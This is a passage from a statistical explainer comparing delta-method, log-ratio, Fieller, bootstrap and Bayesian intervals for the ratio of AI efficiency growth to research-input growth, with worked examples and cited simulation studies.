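In the main example, 1/r = g_R/g_A is 0.8, with a delta-method standard error of 0.28 and an interval of 0.25 to 1.35. Inverting the endpoints gives an interval for r of 0.74 to 4.07, whereas applying the delta method directly to r gave 0.38 to 2.12. An analyst would therefore reject r = 3 when working with r, but reject r = 0.5 when working with 1/r.

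The intervals for r and 1/r can even lead to different conclusions about whether r exceeds 1. Suppose the estimate of r were 2, with the same proportional errors. The interval for r would be 0.61 to 3.39, which includes 1, while the interval for 1/r would be 0.15 to 0.85, which excludes it. Econometricians have known since the 1980s that the results of this type of test can change when the same hypothesis is written in a different form. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) cites work by Gregory and Veall, among others, that shows this.

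Guillot shows how large the effect on coverage can be. He simulated experiments on the dose of a chemical that kills half of a group of honeybees, then computed delta intervals for the ratio of two such doses. With the larger dose in the numerator, the true ratio was 9 and the intervals covered it 95.8% of the time. When he inverted the ratio, coverage was 77.4%, probably because the larger dose was harder to estimate and noise reduces coverage more when it is in the denominator.

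That suggests putting the noisier growth rate in the numerator. In the weak variant this means estimating g_R/g_A, whose interval is −0.17 to 1.77. But this interval includes zero, so taking reciprocals to get r gives all values above 0.57 and all values below −6.05. The guarantee of a finite interval therefore depends on which growth rate the analyst puts in the numerator.

### The reply: work with the logarithm

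Defenders of the delta method can answer both objections by applying it to ln r, which is ln g_A − ln g_R. A small proportional error in a growth rate changes its logarithm by about the same amount, so the standard error of ln r is the ratio's proportional standard error, 0.354 in the main example. The 95% interval for ln r extends 1.96 × 0.354 = 0.693 on either side of ln 1.25. Dividing and multiplying 1.25 by e^0.693, or 2.00, converts this to an interval for r of 0.63 to 2.50.

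This interval extends further above the estimate than below it, as it should, and it can't contain negative values. The result also no longer depends on which growth rate is the numerator, because ln(1/r) = −ln r. The interval for 1/r is 0.40 to 1.60, and inverting it gives 0.63 to 2.50 again. Sherman, Maity and Wang (2011), in *Inferences for the ratio*, study this log-ratio interval alongside Fieller's, which for the main example is 0.58 to 2.71.

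| 95% interval for r | Delta method on r | Delta method on 1/r, inverted | Delta method on ln r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.38 to 2.12 | 0.74 to 4.07 | 0.63 to 2.50 |
| Main example, correlation 0.5 | 0.64 to 1.86 | 0.84 to 2.45 | 0.77 to 2.04 |
| Weak variant | −0.26 to 2.76 | Below −6.05 or above 0.57 | 0.37 to 4.18 |

With a strong denominator the three columns would be almost identical. In the medical tutorial's example, all three versions agree to within 0.001.

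The log version assumes that both growth rates are known to be positive and that their errors are roughly proportional, so that an estimate is about as likely to be double the true value as half of it. The first assumption is easy to accept for AI, since few people doubt that efficiency and research inputs have both been growing. The second is more doubtful, because when an analyst estimates a growth rate by fitting a line to several years of data, the size of the error depends on the scatter of the points and the length of the record, and is much the same whether growth is fast or slow.

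When the errors are of fixed size, as in the worked example, the log interval is too wide on average. In the main example it covers the true r in nearly 99% of samples, and the few misses are split evenly between the two sides. This is a modest drawback for an interval that doesn't depend on which growth rate is the numerator. Published ranges can be more asymmetric than the log interval. For computer hardware, *GATE* gives returns to research of 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. The upper end is 37% above the estimate, whereas a log interval with the same lower end would extend only 21% above it.

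The assumptions matter much more in the weak variant. The log version fails in 1 in 27 samples because the estimate of g_R is negative and has no logarithm. In the other samples, it replaces the original 95% interval for g_R with one that excludes zero. At the central estimate of 0.8, the original interval of −0.08 to 1.68 becomes 0.27 to 2.41. An analyst who reports 0.37 to 4.18 for r has therefore ruled out by assumption that research inputs barely grew, although the data alone could not exclude it.

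## The case for Fieller's method: keep every value of r that a test does not reject

Fieller's method gives a 95% interval for r without first calculating a standard error for the ratio. For each candidate value of r, the analyst tests whether the two estimated growth rates are compatible with it. The values that the test does not reject make up the *Fieller set*. This set is usually a finite interval, but it can have no upper limit when the estimated growth rate in the denominator is not clearly different from zero.

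The British statistician Edgar Fieller published the method in a 1940 paper on standardising insulin and returned to it in 1954. Irwin, in *On the Calculation of the Error of Biological Assays*, credits C. I. Bliss with calculating such limits first, in 1935. In a biological assay, researchers infer the strength of a drug or vitamin from how animals respond to different doses. The estimate has the slope of the response in its denominator, so it becomes unreliable when the slope is close to zero, just as the estimate of r does when g_R is close to zero.

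### Testing one candidate at a time

Call the candidate value ρ. If ρ is the true ratio, the true g_A equals ρ times the true g_R, so g_A − ρ g_R is zero. The same difference calculated from the estimates then follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s_A² − 2ρ cov + ρ²s_R². Dividing by the square root of that variance gives a test statistic,

T(ρ) = (g_A − ρ g_R) / √(s_A² − 2ρ cov + ρ²s_R²)

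which follows the standard normal distribution if ρ is the true ratio. A test at the 5% level rejects ρ if T(ρ) is more than 1.96 from zero in either direction. No step divides by the estimated g_R, so nothing breaks down when that estimate is near zero.

| Candidate ρ | T in the main example | T in the weak variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.23 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
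| 3 | −2.15 | −1.02 |
| 10 | −3.47 | −1.55 |
| 100 | −3.95 | −1.76 |

In the main example, the test rejects r = 0.5 and r = 3 but not r = 1. In the weak variant, it rejects r = 0 but none of the other values in the table, including r = 100.

Nobody has to try the candidates one by one, because algebra finds the limits directly. The test keeps ρ if T(ρ)² is at most z², where z is 1.96 for a 95% set. Multiply both sides by the variance, expand the square and collect the powers of ρ:

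(g_R² − z²s_R²)ρ² − 2(g_A g_R − z²cov)ρ + (g_A² − z²s_A²) ≤ 0

With the figures from the main example, this inequality becomes 0.486ρ² − 1.6ρ + 0.760 ≤ 0. The left side is zero at ρ = 0.58 and ρ = 2.71 and negative in between, so the 95% interval for r is 0.58 to 2.71.

The covariance appears only in the middle term. If the errors in the two growth rates have a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to 0.72–2.18. A correlation of −0.5 widens it to 0.49–3.20.

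### How it differs from the delta method

The solution of the quadratic looks much like the delta method's formula. When the errors are independent, the limits are

[r ± (z/g_R) √((1 − k)s_A² + r²s_R²)] / (1 − k), where k = z²s_R²/g_R²

Setting k to zero in Fieller's method gives exactly the delta method's interval, so the delta method assumes that k is negligible. This is true only if the denominator is many standard errors from zero. In the main example, k is 0.24, and the midpoint of the Fieller interval is r/(1 − k) = 1.64, well above the estimate of 1.25. The interval therefore extends further above the estimate than below it, as it should, because the ratio's distribution is skewed.

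Irwin mentions a British Standard of 1940 that recommended the exact limits unless the slope was more than 7.75 standard errors from zero. He thought it simpler to use the exact limits always, since checking the condition takes almost as much work as calculating them. The main example's figure is 4 standard errors, well below 7.75, so the standard would recommend the exact limits there.

He also compared the approximate and exact limits on real data from laboratories that had each estimated the dose of vitamin E at which half of a group of female rats produce a litter. In one laboratory, the slope was 5.36 standard errors from zero. The approximate 95% limits were 87% and 116% of the estimated dose, and the exact limits were 85% and 116%. In another, the slope was only 2.74 standard errors from zero. The approximate limits were 58% and 172%, and the exact limits were 19% and 143%. Both exact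 limits were lower, so widening the approximate interval would not have corrected it.

### Why the coverage is exact

The Fieller set contains the true r exactly when the test does not reject it. If the errors are normal and the standard errors are known, the test rejects the true value in 5% of samples, so the coverage is exactly 95%. This holds however noisy the denominator is, because T(ρ) at the true ratio has a standard normal distribution whether g_R is 40 standard errors from zero or only half a standard error.

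The misses of Fieller's method are also balanced in the main example. About 2.5% of samples give an interval entirely above the true r, and about 2.5% give one entirely below it. When the delta method's interval misses the true r, it is nearly always too low.

Koschat (1987) proves in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution* that, within a large class of sensible procedures, only Fieller's has exact coverage. An analyst who wants a neater set than Fieller's must therefore give up exact coverage or use a procedure outside that class.

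The Fieller limits can also be read as percentiles of the ratio's own distribution. If the estimated growth rates were the true ones, Marsaglia's formula would put the probability of a ratio below ρ at Φ(−T(ρ)). At the lower limit T is 1.96, so 2.5% of ratios fall below it, and by the same argument 2.5% fall above the upper limit. Kordas and Petrakos (2017), in *The Distribution of the Ratio of Normal Random Variables*, confirm this agreement on a real dataset and note that research on Fieller intervals and research on ratio distributions had developed almost independently. The agreement fails in the weak variant, where negative estimates of g_R are too common to ignore.

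Fieller's method is exact only under its assumptions. Real growth rates have estimated standard errors and are only roughly normal, so simulations are a better guide to practice. Wang, Wang and Carroll (2015), in *The Direct Integral Method for Confidence Intervals for the Ratio*, simulated the ratio of two regression slopes, each estimated from 18 observations with a standard error of 26% of its size, close to the 25% for both growth rates in the main example. Fieller's 95% sets covered the true ratio in 95.05% of 2,000 samples, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary symmetric interval. This result is more convincing because the paper promotes a competing method. However, 5.7% of the Fieller sets had infinite length, and a tenth of them were at least 8.25 wide, although the true ratio was 1.

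Fieller's method can still work well when the data are skewed. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) tested it on samples of 20 in which the numerator or the denominator followed a strongly skewed exponential distribution. Averages of 20 such observations are already close to normal, and Fieller's sets covered the true ratio slightly more often than intended. The results were very different for data so heavy-tailed that a single observation has infinite variance.

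For AI, a wrong standard error is probably the larger danger. If a published standard error for g_R reflects only the scatter around a fitted trend, and not uncertainty about which researchers or compute to count, then the Fieller set and every other interval that uses that standard error will be too narrow.

### Bounded intervals, rays and the whole line

The shape of the Fieller set depends on which way the quadratic in ρ opens. The coefficient of ρ² is g_R² − z²s_R², which is positive if the estimate of g_R is more than z standard errors from zero. The quadratic then opens upwards and is below zero only between its two roots, so the set is an ordinary interval, as in the main example.

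In the weak variant, g_R is 1.78 standard errors from zero and the coefficient is 0.64 − 0.78 = −0.14. The parabola opens downwards, so it is below zero outside its roots, which are −12.1 and 0.46. The Fieller set therefore contains every value below −12.1 and every value above 0.46. If r must be positive, the negative values drop out, leaving a lower limit of 0.46 and no upper limit. Dropping them does not reduce coverage as long as the true r is positive.

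As ρ grows, the terms ρ g_R and ρ²s_R² dominate the test statistic, and T(ρ) approaches −g_R/s_R. Testing whether r could be a million is therefore nearly the same as testing whether g_R could be zero. In the main example, T approaches −4, so the test rejects all sufficiently large candidates. In the weak variant, T approaches −1.78, which is short of the rejection point, so the test does not reject very large candidates and there is no upper limit on r.

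Lye and Hirschberg show the same thing with a plot that most statistical packages can draw. It has ρ on the horizontal axis and shows the straight line g_A − ρ g_R with a 95% band around it. The Fieller set is the range of ρ over which the band includes zero. In both versions of the worked example, the line falls by 0.8 per unit of ρ. For large ρ, the half-width of the band grows by 1.96 s_R per unit. This is 0.39 in the main example, so the top of the band eventually drops below zero and the interval ends. In the weak variant, the half-width grows by 0.88 per unit, faster than the line falls, so the top of the band never drops below zero.

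The shape of the set also depends on the confidence level. In the weak variant, the 80% set is 0.64 to 4.57 and the 90% set is 0.54 to 16.8. The set loses its upper limit at a confidence level of about 92.5%. An analyst whose 95% set has no upper limit can therefore still report a bounded set at a lower confidence level, provided they state that level.

If both growth rates are very noisy, the test may reject nothing at all. When the errors are independent, the largest value that T(ρ)² can take for any ρ is

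(g_A/s_A)² + (g_R/s_R)²

If the estimates stay at 1.0 and 0.8 but the standard errors rise to 0.8 and 0.6, the two terms are 1.56 and 1.78, which add up to 3.34. That is less than 3.84, the square of 1.96, so the test rejects no value of r and the 95% Fieller set is the whole line, even though the ratio estimate is still 1.25. Scheffe (1970), in *Multiple Testing Versus Multiple Estimation*, calls Fieller's set "improper" because it can be trivially true in this way.

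### Lines through the origin

Fieller's method can be pictured on a graph with g_R on the horizontal axis and g_A on the vertical axis. Each possible pair of growth rates is a point, and their ratio is the slope of the line from the origin through that point. In the worked example, the estimates are the point (0.8, 1.0), so the line has a slope of 1.25.

An ellipse around that point represents the errors. Its width spans the 95% interval for g_R, from 0.41 to 1.19, and its height spans the 95% interval for g_A, from 0.51 to 1.49. If the errors are correlated, the ellipse tilts. Two lines from the origin are tangent to the ellipse, one below it with a slope of 0.58 and one above it with a slope of 2.71. Von Luxburg and Franz prove that these slopes are always the Fieller limits.

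The three shapes correspond to three positions of the ellipse:

- If the ellipse stays clear of the vertical axis, both tangents have finite slopes and every line between them does too. The set is an interval.
- If it crosses the vertical axis but does not contain the origin, the wedge between the tangents includes the vertical line, whose slope is infinite. In the weak variant, a line that sweeps through the wedge starts at a slope of 0.46, gets steeper until it is vertical, and then tips over to large negative slopes, ending at −12.1. The two rays are a single wedge.
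- If it contains the origin, there are no tangents. Every line through the origin passes through the ellipse, and the set is the whole line.

The ellipse contains the true pair of growth rates only about 85% of the time. The wedge contains it 95% of the time because it also includes all the points in front of the ellipse and behind it. An ellipse large enough to contain the true pair 95% of the time would give an unnecessarily wide interval for r.

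Replacing the ellipse with a rectangle gives a shortcut that people often use without justification. They divide the numerator's lower limit by the denominator's upper limit, and the numerator's upper limit by the denominator's lower limit. In the main example this gives 0.51/1.19 = 0.43 and 1.49/0.41 = 3.65. von Luxburg and Franz show that the shortcut is safe, but that two 95% intervals guarantee only 90% coverage for the ratio. The shortcut doesn't require knowing the correlation between the errors, but its interval is one and a half times as wide as Fieller's and has a weaker guarantee.

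The picture also shows why Fieller's method, unlike the delta method, gives equivalent intervals whichever growth rate is in the numerator. Swapping the axes turns every slope into its reciprocal, but the tangent lines still touch the ellipse at the same points. Algebraically, testing g_A − ρ g_R = 0 is the same as testing g_R − (1/ρ)g_A = 0. The Fieller interval for 1/r in the main example is therefore 0.37 to 1.74, the reciprocals of 2.71 and 0.58.

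For the weak variant, 1/r is easier to read than r because its Fieller set is a single bounded interval, from −0.08 to 2.19, while the set for r extends to infinity. The interval is bounded because the denominator is now g_A, which is 4 standard errors from zero. Each doubling of efficiency takes at most 2.19 doublings of research effort, which is the same information as "r is at least 0.46".

### What a short record does to the interval

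The multiple of 1.96 is right only if the analyst knows the standard errors. An analyst who estimates them from a short record should use a larger multiple from Student's *t distribution*, because the scatter in a handful of points can by chance be smaller than the true scatter. The size of the multiple depends on the *degrees of freedom*, the number of observations minus the number of quantities fitted to them. A trend line through five yearly points has two fitted quantities, its level and its slope, which leaves three degrees of freedom.

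| Degrees of freedom | Multiple | 95% set for r in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard errors known | 1.96 | 0.58 to 2.71 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.55 to 2.83 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 0.50 to 3.12 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 0.41 to 3.85 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.24 to 6.57 |
| 2 | 4.30 | Everything except −15.8 to −0.10 |

With three degrees of freedom, the upper limit is more than twice as high as with known standard errors. With two, the test's critical value exceeds the 4 standard errors between the denominator and zero, so the set excludes no positive value of r. A denominator 4 standard errors from zero is clearly different from zero only if the standard error is reliable.

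The dataset that Kordas and Petrakos use shows the effect on real measurements. In the eighteenth century, surveyors measured the length of one degree of latitude at five places between Ecuador and Lapland to find out whether the Earth is flattened at the poles, as Newton had predicted. The flattening is expressed as one part in N, and a line fitted to the five points estimates N as a ratio with the slope in the denominator. The slope is 4.6 standard errors from zero, slightly further than g_R in the main example, and the estimate of N is 235. The Fieller interval is 165 to 409 with a multiple of 1.96, and 139 to 755 with the correct multiple for three degrees of freedom. Both intervals contain the modern value, 297, but the first is far too narrow for an estimate based on five measurements.

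Whether the t version is exact depends on how the data arise. In the simplest case, a record gives both growth rates for each year. For any candidate ρ, the analyst subtracts ρ times each year's research growth from that year's efficiency growth, then applies an ordinary one-sample t-test to the differences, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of years. Von Luxburg and Franz prove that the resulting confidence set has exact coverage if the yearly pairs are independent and jointly normal.

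In the earlier example of three years with steady efficiency growth of 1.0, research growth averages 0.8 with a standard error of 0.23. That average is 3.5 standard errors from zero, but with two degrees of freedom it would have to be more than 4.30 away for the test to reject zero. The Fieller set therefore excludes only values of r from −5.16 to 0.56, so the three years of data put no upper limit on r, even though they look fairly orderly. Real growth in consecutive years is also unlikely to be independent, which would leave even less information.

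More often, g_A and g_R come from separate sources with separately estimated standard errors. No exact t version exists for this case, but there is a good approximation that borrows from B. L. Welch's test for comparing two averages. It gives the combined variance

(s_A² + ρ²s_R²)² / (s_A⁴/d_A + ρ⁴s_R⁴/d_R)

degrees of freedom, where d_A and d_R belong to the two separate estimates. The result lies between the smaller of d_A and d_R and their sum.

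The formula for the degrees of freedom contains ρ, so the interval depends on what value is used for it. Wang and colleagues insert the estimated ratio and keep the result fixed. If each growth rate in the main example has three degrees of freedom, this gives six in total and an interval of 0.44 to 3.56. Krishnamoorthy, Lv and Chakraberty (2022), in *A new confidence interval for the ratio of two normal means*, recalculate the degrees of freedom for every candidate value of ρ. Near the ends of the interval, one of the two variances dominates and the total falls to just over three, which widens the interval to about 0.28 to 5.6.

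In their simulations, both versions rejected the true ratio about as often as intended, even with four observations in each group. But both averages in those simulations were at least six standard errors from zero. For noisier growth rates, the recalculated version is the more cautious choice. The gap between 3.56 and 5.6 gives a fair idea of how poorly a few data points constrain the upper limit.

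### Testing r = 1 needs no division

Fieller's test applies directly to the threshold of r = 1, where the statistic is

T(1) = (g_A − g_R) / √(s_A² + s_R² − 2cov)

which is the standard test of whether two quantities are equal. With g_R positive, r exceeds 1 exactly when g_A exceeds g_R, so the question is whether efficiency grows faster than research inputs. If research effort triples each year, for example, r exceeds 1 if efficiency more than triples.

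In the main example, the difference is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.32, so T(1) is 0.62. In the weak variant, the standard error is 0.51 and T(1) is 0.39. Both values of T(1) are far below 1.96, so we cannot distinguish acceleration from slowdown with either dataset.

The two results are close, but the Fieller sets for r look very different, since one ends at 2.71 and the other is unbounded. Noise in g_R is a problem for the ratio because the analyst has to distinguish large values of r from even larger ones. With g_A at 1.0, an r of 10 means a g_R of 0.1 and an r of 1,000 means a g_R of 0.001, and no realistic dataset can tell those apart. The test of r = 1 doesn't require this because it uses the difference g_A − g_R. The difference between two normal estimates is normal, and its mean and variance exist whatever the value of g_R. Extra noise in g_R only makes the test less sensitive.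 The 95% interval for g_A − g_R widens from −0.43 to 0.83 in the main example to −0.81 to 1.21 in the weak variant, and it would stay finite even if g_R were estimated at exactly zero.

The test can therefore give a clear answer about the threshold even when the set for r is unbounded. Suppose that g_A is still 1.0 with a standard error of 0.25, but research inputs have barely grown, so that g_R is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.20. The ratio estimate is 10, which can't be trusted, and the Fieller set excludes only the values from −3.10 to 1.71. But T(1) is 0.9/0.32 = 2.8, so the test rejects r = 1. If research inputs grew at all, r is at least 1.71, so the data support acceleration but put no upper limit on r.

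In the main example, the interval is bounded, but if the example's growth rates are the true ones, the test would reject r = 1 in only about one sample in ten. A difference of 0.2 would be significant only if the standard error of g_A − g_R fell from 0.32 to 0.10, which would take roughly ten times as much independent data. Positively correlated errors would reduce this standard error, but a correlation of 0.5 raises T(1) only to 0.87.

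## The case for the bootstrap: read the interval from resampled ratios

To bootstrap a confidence interval for r, an analyst generates thousands of artificial datasets from the real one, estimates r from each, and reads the interval from the spread of the estimates. This avoids approximating the ratio with a straight line or solving a quadratic, and the interval is automatically skewed if the estimated ratios are.

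The bootstrap's biggest advantage is that it works with any fitting procedure. Suppose an analyst estimated g_A by discarding outliers, adjusting for compute and then fitting a trend. No textbook formula gives the standard error of that estimate or its covariance with g_R, but a computer can repeat all the steps on every artificial dataset.

Erdil and colleagues used the bootstrap for Stockfish, where they estimated r from the exponents of the law of motion. Refitting the law 100 times gave standard errors of 0.079 for λ (estimated at 0.392), 0.066 for β (0.476) and 0.15 for r (0.825). If the errors in λ and β were independent, the delta method would give r a standard error of 0.20. The lower bootstrap figure implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the errors, which the bootstrap accounts for without a separate estimate.

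### The algorithm for r

Start with a record that has a growth rate of efficiency and a growth rate of research inputs for each year.

1. Draw as many years as the record contains, at random and with replacement, so that some years appear more than once and others not at all. Each year brings both of its growth rates with it.
2. Estimate g_A and g_R from the drawn years, using the original procedure.
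3. Divide the two estimates.
4. Repeat a few thousand times.

The bootstrap has to resample the two growth rates in pairs because their errors may be correlated. If a busy year raised both, drawing the two series separately would lose that correlation. In the main example, with a correlation of 0.5, the Fieller interval is 0.72 to 2.18. Drawing the series separately would give roughly 0.58 to 2.71, the interval for independent errors.

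If the growth rates are slopes of trend lines, the analyst can instead resample the deviations from the two lines, keeping each year's pair together, then add them back to the lines and refit. If deviations in neighbouring years are correlated, the analyst should resample blocks of consecutive years.

Resampling requires the original data, which, as Guillot points out, published papers often do not provide. An analyst who has only the estimates and standard errors can still simulate pairs of growth rates from normal distributions (a *parametric* bootstrap), but must get the correlation between the two estimates from another source.

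### Four ways to read the results

The simplest output is the *bootstrap standard error*, the standard deviation of the resampled ratios. Extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated ratio gives a symmetric interval, which has the same drawback as the delta method's interval.

The *percentile interval* is the range of the ratios left after dropping the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. It needs more resamples than the standard error because its ends depend on the few most extreme ratios. In the main example, the upper limit has a simulation error of about 0.36 with 100 resamples, 0.11 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 10,000.

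The *bias-corrected interval* uses different percentiles if the original estimate is not in the middle of the resampled ratios. Let z₀ be the point on the standard normal curve that has the same share of the curve below it as the share of resampled ratios below the estimate. The interval then runs between the percentiles

Φ(2z₀ − 1.96) and Φ(2z₀ + 1.96)

A refinement called BCa also corrects for a standard error that changes with the quantity being estimated. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) surveys BCa and the studentised interval as ways to make standard intervals much more accurate.

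In the main example, half of the resampled ratios are below 1.25, so z₀ is zero and the correction changes nothing. The ratios average about 1.34, but the correction is for bias in the median, and the ratio's median is right.

For the *studentised interval*, the analyst calculates a delta-method standard error for every resampled ratio r* and then the statistic

t* = (r* − r) / SE*

where r is the original estimate. The 2.5% points of t* replace −1.96 and 1.96. In the main example, they are about −2.50 and 1.20, because large ratios come with large standard errors. The lower limit for r is therefore 1.25 − 1.20 × 0.44 = 0.72, and the upper limit is 1.25 + 2.50 × 0.44 = 2.35.

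The table shows all four intervals for normal draws with known standard errors.

| 95% interval for r | Main example | Weak variant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 bootstrap standard errors (1,000 draws) | About 0.15 to 2.35 | Changes greatly from run to run |
| Percentile | 0.58 to 2.71 | About −4.7 to 9.2 |
| Bias-corrected | 0.58 to 2.71 | About 0.2 to 13 |
| Studentised | About 0.72 to 2.35 | About 0.8 to 4.0 |

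### Why the percentile interval matches Fieller's

The percentile interval in the main example is the same as the Fieller interval, and a little algebra shows why. If the resampled growth rates are normal and the resampled g_R is practically never negative, Marsaglia's formula gives the share of resampled ratios below t:

Φ( (t g_R − g_A) / √(s_A² − 2t cov + t²s_R²) )

where g_A and g_R are the original estimates. The lower limit is the t for which this share is 2.5%, so the expression inside Φ is −1.96. At the upper limit it is 1.96. Squaring either equation gives

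(g_A − t g_R)² = 1.96² (s_A² − 2t cov + t²s_R²)

This is Fieller's quadratic, and its roots are 0.58 and 2.71.

As with Fieller's interval, taking the reciprocals of the percentile interval's endpoints gives the interval for 1/r, which here is 0.37 to 1.74. This works because inverting every resampled ratio reverses their order but keeps the same ones at the ends.

The bootstrap and Fieller intervals also match closely on real data. *Alternative Method to Bootstrap to Obtain Confidence Interval for Relative Treatment Difference*, by Yao, Kaur and colleagues, compares the methods on a clinical trial at the drug company Merck, measuring each effect as a percentage difference from placebo. For one outcome, the estimate was −38.3%, with a bootstrap interval of −46.0% to −29.7% and a Fieller interval of −46.7% to −29.3%. The 10,000 bootstrap runs took 78 minutes, while Fieller's formula took no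 measurable time.

For an analyst with two published growth rates and their standard errors, the percentile bootstrap is a slow way to compute Fieller's interval. It becomes worthwhile when the fitting procedure is complicated or the data are clearly not normal. It is also a good check on simpler methods, as *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) recommends. A histogram of the resampled ratios shows whether they are too skewed for a symmetric interval.

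### When some denominators are negative

In the weak variant, about 3.8% of the resampled denominators are negative, so the lowest 2.5% of the ratios all come from denominators slightly below zero. This puts the lower limit of the percentile interval at about −4.7. The upper limit of 9.2 comes from denominators just above zero.

The percentile interval is quite different from the Fieller set, which contains every value above 0.46 and every value below −12.1. The percentile interval includes r = 0, although g_A is four standard errors from zero, so Fieller's test rejects that value. It also excludes r = 100, which the test does not reject. The percentile method ranks ratios from lowest to highest, so it treats large negative and large positive ratios as opposite extremes. Both come from a g_R close to zero, and a tiny change in g_R can turn one into the other.

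Bias correction makes this problem more visible. About 54% of the resampled ratios are below 1.25, so z₀ is 0.095 and the lower limit moves from the 2.5th percentile to the 3.8th. The negative ratios end just below the 3.8th percentile, so the limit jumps from −4.7 to about 0.2. With 1,000 draws, the limit could fall on either side of zero by chance.

The percentile interval still has good coverage here. If the growth rates in the worked example are the true ones, the interval contains r in about 96% of samples in the main example and 97.5% in the weak variant, where the delta method's interval contains it in 89%. When a sample's g_R is near zero, the resampled denominators take both signs and the ratios spread so widely that the interval includes almost any moderate value. But a true r of 100 would be outside nearly all of these intervals.

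In the simulations in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, the percentile interval also had better coverage than the delta method when the denominator was small. The difference narrowed as the samples grew, unless the true denominator shrank too quickly. The simulations used 5,000 datasets for each design and 2,000 resamples for each dataset. The paper also proves that the percentile interval's coverage approaches 95%, but only if the denominator's distance from zero, in standard errors, grows without limit. The proof therefore offers little reassurance when there are only ten years of data and no prospect of more.

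### A standard error that depends on the run

The bootstrap standard error is always finite in practice, because a computer draws a finite number of denominators and none of them is exactly zero. But with normal draws, the ratio has no finite variance, so there is no true value for the standard error to converge to as the number of draws grows.

In the main example, this hardly matters. A run of 1,000 draws typically gives a standard error of about 0.56, somewhat above the delta method's 0.44 because it includes the long upper tail. In the weak variant, the typical value depends on the number of draws:

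| Number of draws | Median bootstrap standard error | Middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 4 to 14 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 13 to 45 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 40 to 144 |

The standard error of the resampled ratios keeps growing as more draws are added. With ten times as many draws, the most extreme ratio is typically about ten times as large, and the standard error rises by a factor of about √10. Erdil and colleagues had this problem with US productivity data, where 100 refits gave r a standard error of 17.4 that, as they say, should really be infinite.

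Percentiles don't have this problem, because they depend on how many ratios are extreme and not on how large those ratios are. For a single measure of spread, an analyst can take half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles, which for a normal distribution equals one standard deviation. This gives 0.46 in the main example and 0.90 in the weak variant, and both figures stabilize as the number of draws rises.

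### Resampling the test statistic instead

Von Luxburg and Franz argue against bootstrapping the ratio directly. Their reasons are that the ratio usually has no variance, which can make bootstrap intervals wrong, and that the resulting intervals can never be unbounded. They prefer a method from Hwang (1995), in *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques*, which resamples Fieller's test statistic. For each resample, the analyst calculates

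T* = (g_A* − r g_R*) / √(s_A*² − 2r cov* + r²s_R*²)

where the stars mark quantities from the resample and r is the original estimate. The value that 95% of the T* stay within, ignoring their signs, replaces 1.96 in Fieller's quadratic. Solving the quadratic with the original growth rates then gives the set for r, which can be an interval, two rays or the whole line.

The studentised interval uses a statistic, t*, that has the same formula as T*, except that the standard error uses the resampled ratio r* in place of r. The more important difference is that the analyst then multiplies the percentiles of t* by one fixed standard error for the ratio, so the interval always has two finite ends. Solving Fieller's quadratic, by contrast, lets the standard error change with each candidate value of r.

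With normal errors and known standard errors, Hwang's bootstrap gives a critical value of 1.96, so its confidence sets for both versions of the worked example are the same as Fieller's. The methods differ when the data are skewed. Franz explains that the coverage error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for Fieller's method and 1/N for Hwang's, where N is the number of observations. Four times as much data would halve Fieller's error and reduce Hwang's to a quarter.

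That advantage was hard to see in the simulations by von Luxburg and Franz. In their test with samples of 20 and a strongly skewed numerator or denominator, Hwang's sets covered the true ratio slightly less often than they should, and Fieller's slightly more often. Using separate upper and lower percentiles of T*, which ought to suit skewed data better, occasionally produced sets with a limit on only one side. Von Luxburg and Franz consider such sets implausible, because a denominator that could have either sign should leave the ratio unbounded in both directions.

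When the data had infinite variance, both methods' intervals contained the true ratio less than 20% of the time instead of the intended 90%. For such data, von Luxburg and Franz propose bootstrapping an interval for each average separately and then dividing one interval by the other, as in the rectangle shortcut. With a resampling scheme designed for heavy tails, coverage never fell below 70%. They recommend this approach only for heavy-tailed data and otherwise prefer Fieller's original method to any bootstrap.

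Software progress may sometimes be that heavy-tailed. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, and Erdil and colleagues had to use a model that allows such jumps. If an analyst resampled eleven yearly growth rates that included one such jump, about 35% of the resamples would leave the jump out and 26% would include it at least twice. The estimates of g_A would then depend mostly on how many times each resample included that year.

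### What a short series allows

A bootstrap draws only from the observed data, so a short record limits the number of distinct resamples. Ignoring order, three years of data give 10, five years give 126, and ten years give 92,378. Ten thousand draws from a five-year record therefore contain at most 126 different datasets.

The percentile interval can be misleading, as the three-year example shows. Efficiency growth is 1.0 each year, and research growth is 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The 27 equally likely ordered draws give only seven different ratios, from 0.83 to 2.5. The lowest and highest ratios each have a probability of 1 in 27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% cut from each tail, so the 95% percentile interval covers the full range. Fieller's method with the t distribution gives no upper limit for the same data.

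Bootstrapping the test statistic gives a more cautious answer. Two of the 27 draws consist of the first year three times or the last year three times. The standard error in these draws is zero, so T* is infinite. They make up 7.4% of the total, so the 95% cutoff for T* is also infinite, and the confidence set includes every value of r.

Longer records have the same problem to a lesser degree. For an average over five years, resampling gives a standard error about 11% smaller than the usual formula does, and the percentile method in effect multiplies it by 1.96 instead of the 2.78 that the t distribution requires. The resulting interval for a growth rate is less than two-thirds as wide as it should be. With normal data, it would cover the true growth rate about 85% of the time, and more resamples would not help.

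## The case for priors and simulation: give each input a distribution and divide the draws

Resampling can't make up for a short record, but analysts often know things that are not in the record. In the weak variant of the worked example, the 95% interval for g_R includes negative growth, though few people doubt that AI research has grown in recent years. With Bayesian methods, the analyst can express such knowledge as a probability distribution for each input, draw a value from each distribution many thousands of times, and divide each pair of draws. The middle 95% of the ratios is the 95% interval for r.

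The arithmetic is the same as in a parametric bootstrap, but each draw is a possible true value of r rather than an estimate that another sample might have produced. The input distributions can therefore include uncertainty that doesn't come from sampling.

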